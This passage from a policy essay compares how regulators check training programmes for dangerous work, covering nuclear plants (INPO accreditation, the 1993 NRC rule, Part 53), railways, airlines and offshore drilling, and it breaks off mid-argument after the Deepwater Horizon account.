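A reviewer cannot check criterion validity in the same way, because nobody trained under the plan has yet done the job. The NRC is too optimistic when it tells reviewers to verify in every phase that the programme measures the outcome it is meant to achieve, "in order to guarantee criterion validity". Careful work in each phase surely makes good performance more likely, but a trainee may meet every objective on a simulator and still freeze in a real emergency. The NRC's own method calls for checking performance at work months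 after the course, which would hardly be necessary if the earlier phases guaranteed good performance.

Reviewers can get some evidence in advance. For a nuclear plant, the most useful source is probably a simulator that copies its control room and lets trainees follow its real procedures. The Code of Federal Regulations requires applicants for an operator licence to have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, and already allows them to make these changes on such a simulator. A reviewer could ask the company to run a trial group through the stuck-valve scenario and report how many found the valve.

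A reviewer can learn more from trainees' simulator marks when the simulator behaves like the real plant. Under the Code, the company may test a simulator against either the actual or the predicted behaviour of the plant, but only predictions exist for a reactor that has never run. If the engineers have misunderstood the pressuriser, the simulator will probably reproduce their mistake, and trainees who learn the wrong behaviour well will get high marks. Trainees also know that an instructor is about to give them an emergency, a warning they wouldn't have on an ordinary shift.

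A company can also try out the course. The NRC describes, but doesn't require, a pilot with a small sample of students and a field test with a whole class under the exact conditions of the eventual training. Both would show whether people learn what the course teaches, but small numbers limit what anyone can conclude. Suppose that twelve trainees take the pilot and all twelve identify the stuck valve. A course that left 22 per cent of its graduates unable to do so would still produce this result about one time in twenty. The reviewer could be fairly confident that the course works for most trainees, but couldn't rule out that one operator in five would miss the valve.

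Evidence from similar plants comes closest to criterion validity, because it concerns people doing the job. If a company has used the same course for ten years at an identical reactor, a reviewer may learn more from its records of how graduates performed there than from the plan. The evidence is weaker the more the plants differ, and the NRC expects each plant's tasks to be unique to its design. It is weakest for a new type of reactor, where a reviewer most needs it. Such a plant has no experienced operators to help with the job analysis, so the NRC allows the company to consult other experts instead.

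A regulator that waits until the plant is running may still not see how operators handle rare emergencies. Suppose that a relief valve sticks open on average once in every fifty years of a reactor's operation. The chance of this happening in the first year is about 2 per cent, so a review of operators' performance twelve months after their course will almost certainly contain no example. The regulator would learn a good deal about weekly tasks but almost nothing about this one, unless it could pool the records of many plants. A hundred similar reactors would provide about two cases a year. For rare emergencies at a single plant, reviewers therefore have to depend mainly on simulators, whether they assess the training before or after the company uses it.

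## How nuclear regulation settled who reviews training

Either a government official or an industry team could check a training programme against the five elements of the systems approach. For most of the 1980s, American regulators and nuclear companies argued over which of them should do it, and over whether companies should be legally required to use the approach.

### An accreditor before a law

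The Kemeny Commission wanted the regulator to accredit the institutions that trained operators. The nuclear companies offered their own body instead. They founded INPO in 1979, and an NRC task force soon reported that INPO would accredit training programmes, according to *Training and Qualification*, a history of the dispute by NRC staff. In December 1981 the Department of Energy told Congress that INPO's programme could train operators and supervisors adequately.

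Congress nevertheless legislated on training in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which became law in January 1983. The act is mainly about the disposal of spent fuel, but Senator Lowell Weicker of Connecticut sponsored a provision on training that became section 306. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission training authorization* required the NRC to issue, within twelve months, "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on the training and qualifications of operators, supervisors, technicians and other operating staff. The regulations or guidance "shall establish" requirements for simulator training, for refresher examinations and for the instruction that companies give. The NRC could evidently issue something less formal than a regulation, but it was much less clear that it could require nothing.

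Meanwhile, INPO went ahead with accreditation. Its National Nuclear Accrediting Board held its first formal meeting in Atlanta in August 1983 and accredited five programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant. Under INPO's procedure, a team visits the plant and writes a report, and the Board then decides whether to accredit. The Board can later put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. By the early 1990s, companies were renewing their accreditation every four years. A plant normally needed it for ten programmes, covering jobs from control-room operator to electrician and chemistry technician.

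### Would a rule destroy initiative?

In February 1984, a month after Congress's deadline, the NRC's staff proposed a rule that set no hours of teaching or years of schooling. Each company would use the systems approach, which the staff borrowed from the Department of Defense, to work out what its jobs required. The NRC would evaluate whether the company's programme was appropriate and effective. The staff wanted companies to be legally bound and the government to review their programmes, but they do not seem to have asked for a veto over every plan before its first use.

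The industry objected strongly. Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's retiring president, asked the Commission to wait until the industry could draft its own proposals. He warned that a rule would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". An official of NUMARC, a committee the power companies had formed to deal with the NRC on such matters, said that a rule would "destroy industry initiative". The industry argued that under a rule, companies would settle for the legal minimum instead of aiming at INPO's higher standard, making plants less safe.

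This could happen, but it would not settle the matter. Nobody in the dispute seems to have had real figures, but an invented example shows why. Suppose that sixteen of twenty companies voluntarily train their operators on thirty emergency scenarios, while the other four cover only five. The average is 25. The regulator then requires fifteen. The four worst companies increase their training to fifteen scenarios, but half of the other sixteen cut theirs to fifteen because they assume the government's minimum is enough. The average falls to 21, as the industry feared, yet the worst-trained crews now practise three times as many emergencies as before. If most of the danger comes from the worst companies, the public may well be safer.

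In June 1984 Victor Gilinsky, a commissioner whose second term was ending, dissented from the Commission's decision. He complained that companies had pressed the Commission into "a feeble approach toward shift experience requirements" and concluded that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members". His complaint was about how much experience the people on each shift should have, so it did not directly defend the staff's training rule, but it bears on whether the industry could be trusted with training.

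It is unclear what the commissioners decided that month, because two accounts conflict. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Worker Training*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that they voted three to two for a policy statement instead of a rule, with Gilinsky in the minority. According to the NRC history, the two dissenters wanted the policy statement, and the staff kept revising their proposed rule until September. The accounts agree on the Commission's final position.

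The industry group NUMARC then promised that every plant that had loaded fuel before 1985 would have ten key programmes ready for accreditation by the end of 1985 or 1986 (the NRC's history gives both dates). In January 1985 Senator Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to create a national academy to train nuclear plant staff, which would have taken over part of the companies' role in training.

In March 1985 the Commission published a policy statement that gave the industry most of what it wanted. The Commission endorsed INPO's accreditation and said it would make no new training rules for two years if the industry kept its promise. It also kept responsibility for evaluating companies' training and said it would watch INPO's progress.

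### How good was the accreditation?

INPO set up a National Academy for Nuclear Training in September 1985 to run the process, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. If each site needed the usual ten, this was about 42 per cent of the total for those sites alone. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set tight deadlines for the rest and promised that INPO would publicly name companies that missed them, causing them "considerable public embarrassment". The companies were moving quickly, but they also faced a possible federal rule in two years.

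Between March 1985 and March 1987, the NRC looked into whether INPO was accrediting the right programmes, which a count of accreditations doesn't show. Its staff accompanied INPO teams as observers, sat in on the Accrediting Board and inspected plants. They also wrote criteria for the five elements of the systems approach and used them to audit programmes at eight companies that already had accreditation. They concluded that the industry was making progress in improving its training.

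This was a reasonable check on whether INPO approved obviously bad programmes, and INPO seems to have passed it. But if one accredited company in ten had a badly flawed programme, an audit of eight companies chosen at random would miss every flawed one about 40 per cent of the time. The INPO teams also knew when NRC observers were watching them. And since all eight companies were accredited, the audits could not show how much INPO had improved their training.

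The criteria also mostly covered method, so meeting them was only weak evidence that operators would do their jobs well. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom because operators were sleeping on duty, in the same month that the evaluation ended.

In November 1988 the Commission revised its policy statement and went further than the staff's 1987 conclusion, calling the accreditation programme effective in ensuring that people were qualified for their jobs. It also ended the discretion in inspection and enforcement that it had allowed itself in this area since 1985. It still issued no binding rule, because it believed its guidance already satisfied section 306.

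Lochbaum faulted the NRC for needing outside pressure to act, but he judges that the whole process made plants safer. Before Three Mile Island, many companies had no simulator and sent their operators to train on the reactor manufacturers' simulators. By 2016, control-room operators at all plants had ready access to simulators and spent every sixth week in retraining. Lochbaum attributes the 37 years without another such accident partly to better training. Much of this improvement is easy to believe, but the spread of simulators makes it even harder to tell how much INPO contributed.

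### *Public Citizen v. NRC* and the 1993 rule

Public Citizen, the campaign group that Ralph Nader founded, thought that the NRC had not done what Congress ordered. It petitioned for binding regulations in 1986 and sued while the petition was pending. The NRC refused the petition in January 1987. The federal appeals court in Washington then dismissed the suit, because the deadline for challenging the 1985 policy statement had passed and the NRC had not yet refused the petition when Public Citizen sued. When the NRC published its revised statement in 1988, the group could challenge this new decision, and it sued again within 60 days.

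This time it won. In April 1990 the court held that the NRC "must establish instructional requirements, and nonmandatory suggestions fail to do this". Section 306 let the agency choose between regulations and guidance, but either had to contain requirements, and a company could ignore the policy statement without breaking any law. The NRC asked the full court to rehear the case and NUMARC appealed to the Supreme Court, but both had failed by the end of November.

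The judges ruled only on what Congress had told the NRC to do. They did not rule against self-regulation or find that government reviewers would judge training better than INPO, so the case is not evidence that approval by officials works. The ruling meant that companies would have a legal duty to train their staff systematically, and that the NRC would have a requirement to enforce if a company or INPO grew careless.

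The commissioners now had to decide how much to change, and they wanted to change very little. In 1991 they unanimously rejected the staff's first draft as "highly prescriptive" and likely to disrupt successful programmes. They told the staff to require the systems approach and to cover the same jobs as INPO's accreditation did. INPO agreed to place its accreditation criteria in the NRC's public document room, so outsiders could at least read them. The NRC received 30 comments on its published proposal, almost all from people and companies in the nuclear industry. Most commenters thought the rule unnecessary, and one asked the agency to try once more to overturn the court's decision. The NRC made only one change to the rule in response, giving one category of staff a new title.

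The NRC issued the final rule in April 1993, more than ten years after Congress had given it twelve months to do so. The NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1993) requires each company to have a training programme based on the systems approach for nine categories of staff, including shift supervisors, maintenance workers, and radiation protection and chemistry technicians. Licensed control-room operators stayed under a separate set of rules. The NRC accepts INPO's accreditation as one way to comply, if the company also carries out the accredited programme effectively. A company may do without accreditation, in which case the NRC inspects its programme directly.

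The agency expected companies with accredited programmes to face no extra cost and to make no changes to those programmes. It accepted the job analyses they had already done. Companies had until November 1993 to comply, a month longer than the NRC (1993) had first announced.

The rule never properly tested the industry's prediction about initiative. It was mandatory, as the industry had feared, but the NRC had written it to fit what companies were already doing. Accreditation survived the rule, so a legal duty and an industry accreditor can coexist. But that doesn't show what would have happened if the NRC had set demanding requirements of its own in 1984, when most of the accreditation had yet to be done.

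### Approval, accreditation and inspection at existing plants

Regulators supervise control-room operators most closely. The regulation, as reprinted by FindLaw, requires a company to have its refresher programme for them "reviewed and approved by the Commission". Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had proposed compulsory refresher programmes before Three Mile Island, out of concern that operators would get few chances to practise start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies.

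But the Commission can approve a training programme without its officials having read every lesson plan. The NRC's 2026 draft review guide treats INPO's accreditation as an acceptable way for current large reactors to meet the training requirements for control-room operators and other staff. The outsider who reviews the programme in detail at these plants will therefore often come from INPO. A company that applies to store spent fuel under a separate licence must submit its staff training and certification programme with the application, and the NRC's *Operator training and certification program* does not mention accreditation.

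The 1993 rule does not require prior approval for the nine categories it covers. Instead, the NRC monitors INPO and the plants. It nominates people from outside its staff to sit on the Accrediting Board with full voting rights, sends employees to observe some of the Board's meetings and INPO's site visits, and reviews changes to the accreditation criteria. This oversight partly addresses the concern that an accreditor will be lenient with the companies that pay for it.

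Accreditation is poorly suited to a plant that has not yet opened. The regulation, as published on FindLaw, requires a company applying for an operating licence to have its training programme running 18 months before it loads fuel. Several companies complained in 1992 because INPO's accreditation partly depended on experience running the plant. The NRC agreed that a new plant would not have accreditation so early but kept the deadline, noting that the rule didn't require accreditation. The first electricians and chemistry technicians at a new plant might therefore train under a programme that no outside body had formally approved.

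The NRC continued to inspect training only for cause. While the rule was in draft, the commissioners asked whether a different approach to inspection would be better, and the staff answered that there was no need for "proactive" training inspections. Since 1995 its procedure has required inspectors to confirm that an inspection is an appropriate response to a known performance problem. They look for signs of declining performance in incident reports, examination results and the observations of the inspectors who work at each plant. Depending on what they find, the NRC may deal with an immediate danger, re-examine the operators, or inspect either every training programme or only one aspect of a few programmes.

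A plant can also lose its standing with INPO without breaking the law. If the Board puts a plant's training programme on probation, NRC inspectors read INPO's report at the site and discuss the problems with the company. If they find nothing that matters much for safety, the NRC may do no more. Otherwise, it can re-examine the operators, inspect the programme or ask the company to justify continued operation. If the report shows no safety problem but the plant's performance is declining, inspectors normally wait until probation ends before inspecting the training. If the Board withdraws accreditation because the systems approach has broken down, they inspect immediately.

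The NRC says it treats probation so mildly because INPO accredits to a "standard of excellence", which is higher than the legal minimum. This makes sense, and the mild treatment probably helps INPO to be strict, since the Board can punish a company without closing its plant. But the public learns little. In their monthly report, the inspectors mention that they read INPO's report and describe any safety problem, but they don't say whether the plant is on probation. Pate's threat of public embarrassment would work better if the public knew which companies had plants on probation.

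For-cause inspection also comes late by design. Lochbaum describes a company that stopped training workers for certain refuelling tasks. Years later, untrained workers failed to fit the head back on a reactor vessel because they misunderstood both methods for checking that it was in place. In the meantime, the plant's performance may have given inspectors no warning. A reviewer who had to approve the cut in advance could have asked who would do the refuelling, but might have approved it anyway.

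### Plants that need their operators and plants that don't

On 30 March 2026, thirty-three years after its training rule, the NRC published Part 53, an optional route to a licence for any type of commercial reactor, including designs unlike Three Mile Island's. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal code, lists section 306 among the legal authorities for Part 53, the *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

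Part 53 divides plants into two classes, which the eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* calls "self-reliant-mitigation" and "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facilities. A self-reliant plant's design must keep an accident within the safety limits without anyone's help. Every other plant is interaction-dependent.

The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five tests for the self-reliant class, and a plant must pass all of them:

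1. The plant meets its safety limits without relying on people to control an accident.
2. The company's risk assessment shows the same for each event it analyses.
3. When the company assigns safety functions to people, machines or the plant's natural properties, it assigns none that depends on human action.
4. No believable human error can disable the safety features, and no believable equipment failure requires someone to work them by hand.
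5. The analysis of accidents finds no important human action that the plant needs as an extra layer of defence.

The reactor at Three Mile Island would have failed the fourth test, because its crew could turn down the emergency pumps and somebody had to close the backup valve by hand. The first premise of the case for prior approval depends on whether operators can cause or prevent a catastrophe at a particular plant, and the two classes put that question into law.

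For licensed operators at interaction-dependent plants, the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires the company to get NRC approval for its initial and refresher training before using it, and for its examination programmes. The company must also submit each initial examination for approval before any candidate sits it. Operators take a full refresher examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails stops doing licensed work until they have retrained and passed. Under the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the NRC decides on these programmes as part of the plant's licence, so a company with an unsatisfactory programme may have to wait for permission to run the reactor.

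The eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires companies to get the NRC's prior approval for their training and examination programmes even at self-reliant plants, where the design has removed much of the danger from human error. The NRC supervises these plants less afterwards than it does interaction-dependent plants. The company must let an official attend the examinations, but it doesn't have to submit each one for approval. It proposes its own interval between refresher examinations. It can also excuse someone from an examination if its approved programme allows this, whereas at interaction-dependent plants only the Commission can.

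These operators hold a general licence, which in NRC practice covers everyone who meets its conditions without an individual application. If no official decides whether each person is competent, the programme that trains and tests them is the obvious thing left to check. This may be the best reason for keeping approval. Operators at a self-reliant plant also still monitor the reactor, send out maintenance crews and must be able to shut the reactor down immediately. But the public gains less from reviewing their training, and a company could reasonably ask why it needs the same permission as a plant where a mistake might melt the core.

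The NRC seems to answer this by matching the content of the programme to the risk. In *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), a guide for staff who review examination programmes under Part 53, the agency expects these programmes to be smaller than those at today's plants, because the new plants should rely less on operators. A company may design its own examinations around what its operators do, but it must give the reviewer a list of any knowledge and skills that none of its examinations covers. This list helps because judging a gap is easier for a reviewer than finding it.

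The rules are looser for other staff at both classes of plant. The eCFR's *Training and qualification of commercial nuclear personnel* covers supervisors, technicians and others, such as people who operate equipment outside the control room. The company must base their training on the systems approach, have it in place before loading fuel and early enough to produce qualified staff, and keep records for inspectors, but it doesn't need the NRC's approval first. A shift supervisor who directs control-room operators at an interaction-dependent plant also needs a senior operator's licence, so the NRC approves the training for that part of the job.

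| Staff | Current large reactors | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operators: training | The NRC approves it, and accepts INPO's accreditation as meeting the standard | The NRC approves it before use | The NRC approves it before use |
| Control-room operators: examinations | Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test to NRC standards | The NRC approves the programme and each initial examination | The NRC approves the programme and may attend examinations |
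| Supervisors, technicians and others | INPO accredits the training, or the NRC inspects it | The NRC can inspect it | The NRC can inspect it |

The eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* lets a company alter an approved operator training programme without new approval, provided the change fits the regulations, the plant's licence and what the NRC originally approved. This is looser than the rule for underground mines, but it is a sensible compromise for a method that depends on constant revision. If a valve stuck open at one plant, other companies would want to add the case to their simulator sessions within a week, not after months of correspondence. The risk is that a company trims its programme a little each year, with no single change large enough to need consent. The NRC is stricter about the training of armed guards, and a company needs prior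 approval for any change that would make the training plan less effective.

Part 53 also requires some of the alternatives to training that the Three Mile Island accident suggested. The control room must show directly whether relief valves are open or shut, and each company must have a programme for learning from operating experience.

Companies that build advanced reactors can't yet rely on INPO to accredit their training. In its draft guide of July 2026, which deals with plants licensed under the older rules, the NRC says that INPO has not developed an accreditation scheme for advanced reactors, and that NRC staff would have to review and approve any new scheme. The NRC would then approve the accreditor's standards, and one decision could cover training at dozens of plants, which would save a great deal of repeated work. But if the standards left out an important emergency, every accredited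 plant might leave it out too.

The draft also moves away from inspecting training only for cause, since new reactors that do without accreditation may face periodic reviews even when nothing has gone wrong. The public could comment on the draft until 21 August (NRC, 2026). Power Magazine reports that the NRC proposed 17 reforms in July 2026, including amendments to Part 53, after an executive order called for a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

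### Britain and Canada

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation can require companies to submit training and qualification arrangements for approval, but it doesn't have to. Under condition 10 of the standard nuclear site licence, the company must make adequate arrangements to train everyone on the site whose responsibilities could affect safety. Condition 12 restricts work that could affect safety to suitably qualified and experienced people, and requires the company to appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise the most important operations. Under both conditions, the regulator can choose which parts of the arrangements it wants to approve. Once it has approved them, the company can't change those parts without the regulator's agreement. Britain does not license individual reactor operators, but the regulator can tell a company that a duly authorised person is unfit, and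 the company must then stop using that person in the role.

Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, reviews training programmes and also certifies individual workers. A company applying for a licence to operate a reactor must describe its training programme and how it will requalify its workers. The Commission expects companies to use a systematic approach to training much like the American one. It certifies people for the most important jobs, including reactor operators and shift supervisors, after they have trained and passed their examinations.

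The British arrangement is attractive for a regulator with few staff because it can closely read the plans that worry it and leave the rest alone. But officials have to know which plans to worry about, and they would probably not call in a plan like the one at the invented chemical plant, which was decent except that it lacked the broken-gauge session.

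## How railways, aviation, offshore drilling and pipelines check training

Railways, airlines, offshore drillers and pipeline companies must all plan how they prepare people for dangerous work, but only airlines generally need a regulator's consent before they use the plan. American nuclear regulators deal with a few dozen companies, so they can study a training plan before a reactor starts. The agencies that oversee railways and pipelines deal with many more companies, most of them small.

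### Railways: start first, hear the objections later

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal while its driver was texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act. One of its many provisions required railways and their contractors to submit training plans to the government "for approval".

The Federal Railroad Administration at first read this partly as a demand for prior approval. Its draft rule of 2012 would have required a new company to file its plan 90 days before opening and wait for the agency's consent. A trade association of railway contractors objected that joint ventures often form quickly and want to start work soon afterwards. The final rule of 2014 dropped both the 90-day notice and the wait for consent.

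Under section 243.109, as amended by the Federal Railroad Administration in May 2026, a company's training plan "is considered approved and may be implemented immediately upon submission". This applies to both initial and refresher training. The agency reads the plan afterwards and tells the company about any deficiencies, and the company then has 90 days to submit a corrected version. The company may keep using the deficient parts until the agency approves the new ones, unless the agency orders otherwise. Companies can also put large revisions into effect on the day they file them, and need only report routine updates once a year.

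In its 2014 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration explained why it approves training programmes on filing instead of making companies wait. In its experience, the wait was companies' main worry about approval. It expected most small railways and contractors to adopt shared programmes that it had already approved, so any problems would probably be in how they carried them out, and officials find those problems through audits and investigations. It also noted that a hidden fault in a programme often takes several years to emerge. Because approval on filing is open-ended, the agency can raise such a fault long after the company has started.

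This is a reasonable argument for strong powers to act after a programme starts, but a weaker one against reviewing it beforehand. Some faults take years to surface because nobody looked for them at the start. The agency gave no figures on how many faults its reviewers had found or missed on paper in other programmes, so it is hard to tell whether such reviews catch more faults than they miss.

The agency also receives too little information to find many important faults in training. A company must list its categories of staff, the federal rules each category has to follow, and its courses, with their length and teaching method. It doesn't have to send lesson plans, instructors' guides or tests unless the agency asks. If a railway's course for track inspectors never taught them to recognise one type of rail crack, the gap would probably be visible only in the lesson plan.

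The filing is better suited to catching a cruder problem, which is unstructured training on the job. Many railway workers learned by following an experienced colleague, who might let them practise or only let them watch. For each task learned on the job, the rule requires the company to write down the steps, the conditions for practice and the standard of success. An official can easily check whether the company has done this. The agency expected the worst plans to simply describe the company's old informal habits.

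A railway must also send its plan to the president of each union that represents the affected staff, and the union has 90 days to comment. The railway may already be using the plan throughout that period.

### One plan for many small railways

The Federal Railroad Administration estimates that the rule applies to about 784 railways, 300 contractors and 109 training organisations, and that 94 per cent of the railways are small. These figures are rough, because the agency uses different ones (1,155 railways, 435 contractors and 40 training organisations) to estimate paperwork in the same document. A railway with a dozen employees is unlikely to have anyone who knows how to design a course.

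Such a railway can adopt a model programme instead. A trade association, a training business or another railway writes the programme and gets it approved. The small railway then files only the programme's identifying code, details specific to its own business, and any departures from the model. It must obtain the course materials from the developer, who may charge a fee. If the developer later revises the programme, it must tell the companies that use it, and each must either adopt the changes or explain to the agency how its own programme will differ.

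In 2014 the agency expected that 1,459 small companies and 11 larger ones might use model programmes. Its 2026 estimates assume that 30 such programmes exist. If those 30 served all 1,470 companies, officials would have to read 30 full plans instead of 1,470, and could read each far more carefully. When a commenter doubted that the agency would have time to examine every course, the agency cited model programmes as part of its answer.

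As with an accreditor's standards, a gap in a popular model course could spread to hundreds of railways. A small railway could also end up teaching a lot of material it doesn't need, but the developer can reduce that risk by dividing the course into modules. The agency gives the example of a railway whose track is all of the lowest grade, which could use only the modules on that kind of track.

Colleges and training businesses that teach railway staff need explicit approval from the Federal Railroad Administration, and filing alone isn't enough. The agency reasoned that employers and students want to know a course meets the federal standard before they pay for it. So it does require prior approval where one decision covers all of a training school's customers.

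### Eighteen years from law to refresher

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | Congress requires railways and contractors to submit training plans |
| February 2012 | The agency proposes a rule |
| November 2014 | It issues the final rule, with filing deadlines from January 2018 for larger companies and January 2019 for small ones |
| May 2017 and April 2018 | It delays the deadlines by a year each time |
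| January 2020 | It grants a further delay to contractors and most smaller railways |
| October 2022 | It proposes to simplify and clarify the rule |
| May 2026 | It issues the amendments, which take effect on 14 July |
| 31 December 2026 | Small companies' deadline for refresher training, a year later than before |

Approval on filing spared companies from waiting for an official to read their plans, but it didn't bring the training any sooner. Most of the delay came from the time the agency took to write the rule and from the extensions companies asked for. A prior approval scheme with a strict 60-day limit, imposed in 2009, would have been quicker.

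The agency calculates that the latest extension saves small companies $1.1 million, because about 3,500 employees will each miss four hours of refresher training. It estimates that the amendments have no costs, so it put no value on the safety that the missed training might have provided. Yet in 2014 it justified the rule by arguing that better training would prevent accidents.

In 2014 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the rule would cost about $291 million in present value over twenty years, and would pay for itself if it cut the relevant accidents and incidents by 4.59 per cent, or about 118 a year. The agency believed that training could do this but had no estimate of how many accidents the rule would prevent. Most of the cost was for training people, so the calculation is little help in judging whether government review of the plans is worthwhile.

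The 2026 amendments also let experienced staff skip part of their refresher training by passing a test. Small railways had argued that only about 2 per cent of their workers fail the existing operating tests, and that only those workers should need a refresher. The agency chose to require a different test because the existing ones may not cover new equipment or all of a worker's critical duties. Employees get one attempt and must take the training if they fail.

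According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Training Standards Rule*, a web page that explains the scheme, larger companies must also review each year whether their training has left gaps in how employees perform, and adjust it if necessary. This resembles the last element of the systems approach to training, but the agency estimates that only 22 railways are large enough to have to do it.

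### Signal workers need approval first

The same agency uses a much stricter system for the people who install, test and repair railway signals. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) requires each railway to write a programme for certifying these workers, and the programme is not approved until the agency sends a letter explaining why it approved it. According to the eCFR's *FRA review of certification programs*, the agency typically answers within 120 days, but the programme remains unapproved if the answer takes longer. A railway also needs the agency's consent before it makes a significant change. The agency can withdraw an approval, and it publishes the programmes, the comments on them and its decisions.

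Under the eCFR's *Implementation schedule for certification programs*, railways that were already running signal systems may continue while they wait for approval, although the agency may treat a railway that carries on after two rejections as having no programme. Federal Railroad Administration (2026), a notice published in May, repeats that newer railways, those that began running after 22 July 2024, must have approval before they install or operate a signal system. This distinction is sensible because halting a working railway while its programme is reviewed would certainly cause disruption, and the benefit is uncertain.

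The stricter system may not last. *Signal Workers Dodge Certification Bullet in Latest FRA Reversal Proposal*, from the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk, reports that the agency has proposed abolishing the signal workers' rule. PolicyRisk's *Railroad Regulators Backtrack* reports a similar proposal for train dispatchers and a pause in the review of programmes already submitted. Both are brief secondhand summaries. The signal rule was still in the federal code in early August 2026.

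### Airlines: permission in two stages

An airline needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it starts training, and again after the FAA has evaluated that training. Under the eCFR's *Training program and revision*, the airline first sends the FAA an outline of its programme and curriculum, with any other information the agency requests. If the outline meets the rules, the FAA grants initial approval in writing and the airline may start teaching. The FAA then evaluates how effective the training is and tells the airline what to correct. It grants final approval only if the airline shows that everyone who completes the course is adequately trained for the job.

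Approving training in two stages is a good solution to the nuclear reviewers' problem of judging a plan that nobody has used. The FAA can refuse a plainly bad curriculum at the start without treating a good outline as proof that the course works. The second stage can't show how pilots will fly two years later, but it gives the regulator evidence about real trainees while the airline's approval is still at stake.

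The FAA can require an airline to change its programme even after final approval. The airline has 30 days to ask the agency to reconsider, and a request suspends the order until the agency decides, except in an emergency. An airline that wants to revise its programme goes through the same two stages as for a new one.

Even so, approved training can have a serious gap. In February 2009 a turboprop flown by Colgan Air stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and fifty people died. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled the nose up, which is the opposite of what he should have done. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that airline training of the time did not fully prepare crews for an unexpected stall. Pilots practised recovering at the first warning, in an exercise they knew was coming, and did not learn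 to recover from a full stall. The FAA had approved programmes like this across the industry. In 2013 it told airlines to teach recovery from full stalls. The reviewers had presumably judged each programme against a standard that had the same gap, so reading the programmes more carefully would not have helped much. (The two later crashes of the 737 MAX raised harder questions about what regulators had known when they set pilots' training.)

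Since 1990 airlines have also been able to use an alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program. The traditional rules set hours and a fixed list of manoeuvres. In the program, the airline works out its own training objectives, much as a nuclear company does under the systems approach, and trains crews until they meet them. It needs FAA approval to move from design to trial and then to regular use. It must also collect data on how its crews and instructors perform, and it sends the FAA results with the pilots' names removed.

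One of the most useful parts is the "first look", in which pilots returning for refresher training fly certain manoeuvres before any briefing or practice. Instructors can then see how much skill has faded since the last session. Suppose 5 of 100 crews mishandle an engine failure on the first look one year and 15 do so the next, but all 100 handle it perfectly by the end of the session in both years. The airline would know that it should teach the manoeuvre more often or differently, but a regulator who saw only the final marks would see no change.

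The data make it safer for the FAA to give airlines freedom over training. An airline normally starts with a refresher cycle of up to two years and can ask for up to three if its results justify it. This works because airlines employ many pilots who fly the same few types of aircraft, and simulators let them all attempt the same rare emergency. A railway with six signal workers could collect data for a decade and learn very little.

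### Offshore drilling: from approved schools to audits

The federal government used to approve training in well control, the most dangerous part of a drilling crew's job, but stopped in 2000. Well control means keeping oil and gas under pressure from rushing up the well. The crew does this mainly with the weight of the drilling mud, and as a last resort with a stack of valves called a blowout preventer. Before 2000, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the agency then in charge, approved the schools that taught well control and decided what they should teach.

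In August 2000 the MMS issued a rule that replaced the approved schools with companies' own training plans, and gave companies two years to switch. The old system could show that a driller had attended the right course, but not that he could control a well. Companies also drilled in different depths of water with different equipment, and a fixed curriculum was slow to adapt to these differences. The MMS wanted the company that held the lease to take responsibility for the result and choose how to achieve it.

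The rule required each company to write a plan covering the content, length, method and frequency of its training. The plan also had to cover how the company would check its contractors' training and verify that people could do their jobs. The company kept the plan and showed it to the MMS on request. Officials could audit the training, interview staff, give them written or oral tests, or watch them work on a simulator or a live well. If officials found the training poor, they could order a new plan or seek penalties.

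On paper, this was a better way to find out whether drillers were competent than approving a school. An inspector who tests a crew on a simulator can see how it performs, which he can't learn from a curriculum. But these powers help only if the agency has enough skilled inspectors to use them, and only for the emergencies those inspectors think to test.

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, were preparing to seal the well and leave it for later production. To check that the cement at the bottom was holding back the oil and gas, they ran a negative-pressure test, in which the crew reduces the pressure inside the well and watches for pressure building up again or fluid flowing out. The drill pipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch, a clear sign that the well was not sealed. A second, smaller pipe showed no flow. The crew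 and BP's supervisors dismissed the high pressure as a harmless effect of the heavy drilling mud and took the lack of flow as proof that the well was sealed. That night gas reached the rig and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

As at Three Mile Island, people had two conflicting readings, trusted the wrong one, and explained the other away with a theory. The national commission that President Obama set up to investigate reported in January 2011 that neither BP nor Transocean, which owned the rig and employed most of its crew, had written procedures for interpreting the test or had formally trained their staff to do it. The commission also thought the crew lacked proper training for an emergency on that scale, and recommended simulations and drills. Later that year a committee of the US National Academies urged the industry to greatly expand its formal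 training.

The *Deepwater Horizon* blowout also followed a warning. Four months earlier, gas had entered a well under another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after the crew had relied on a successful pressure test and stopped watching closely. That crew shut the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation on the lessons, but according to the commission, the *Deepwater Horizon* crew never received it.

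It would be easy to conclude that the MMS should not have given up approval in 2000. I doubt that the history supports this.

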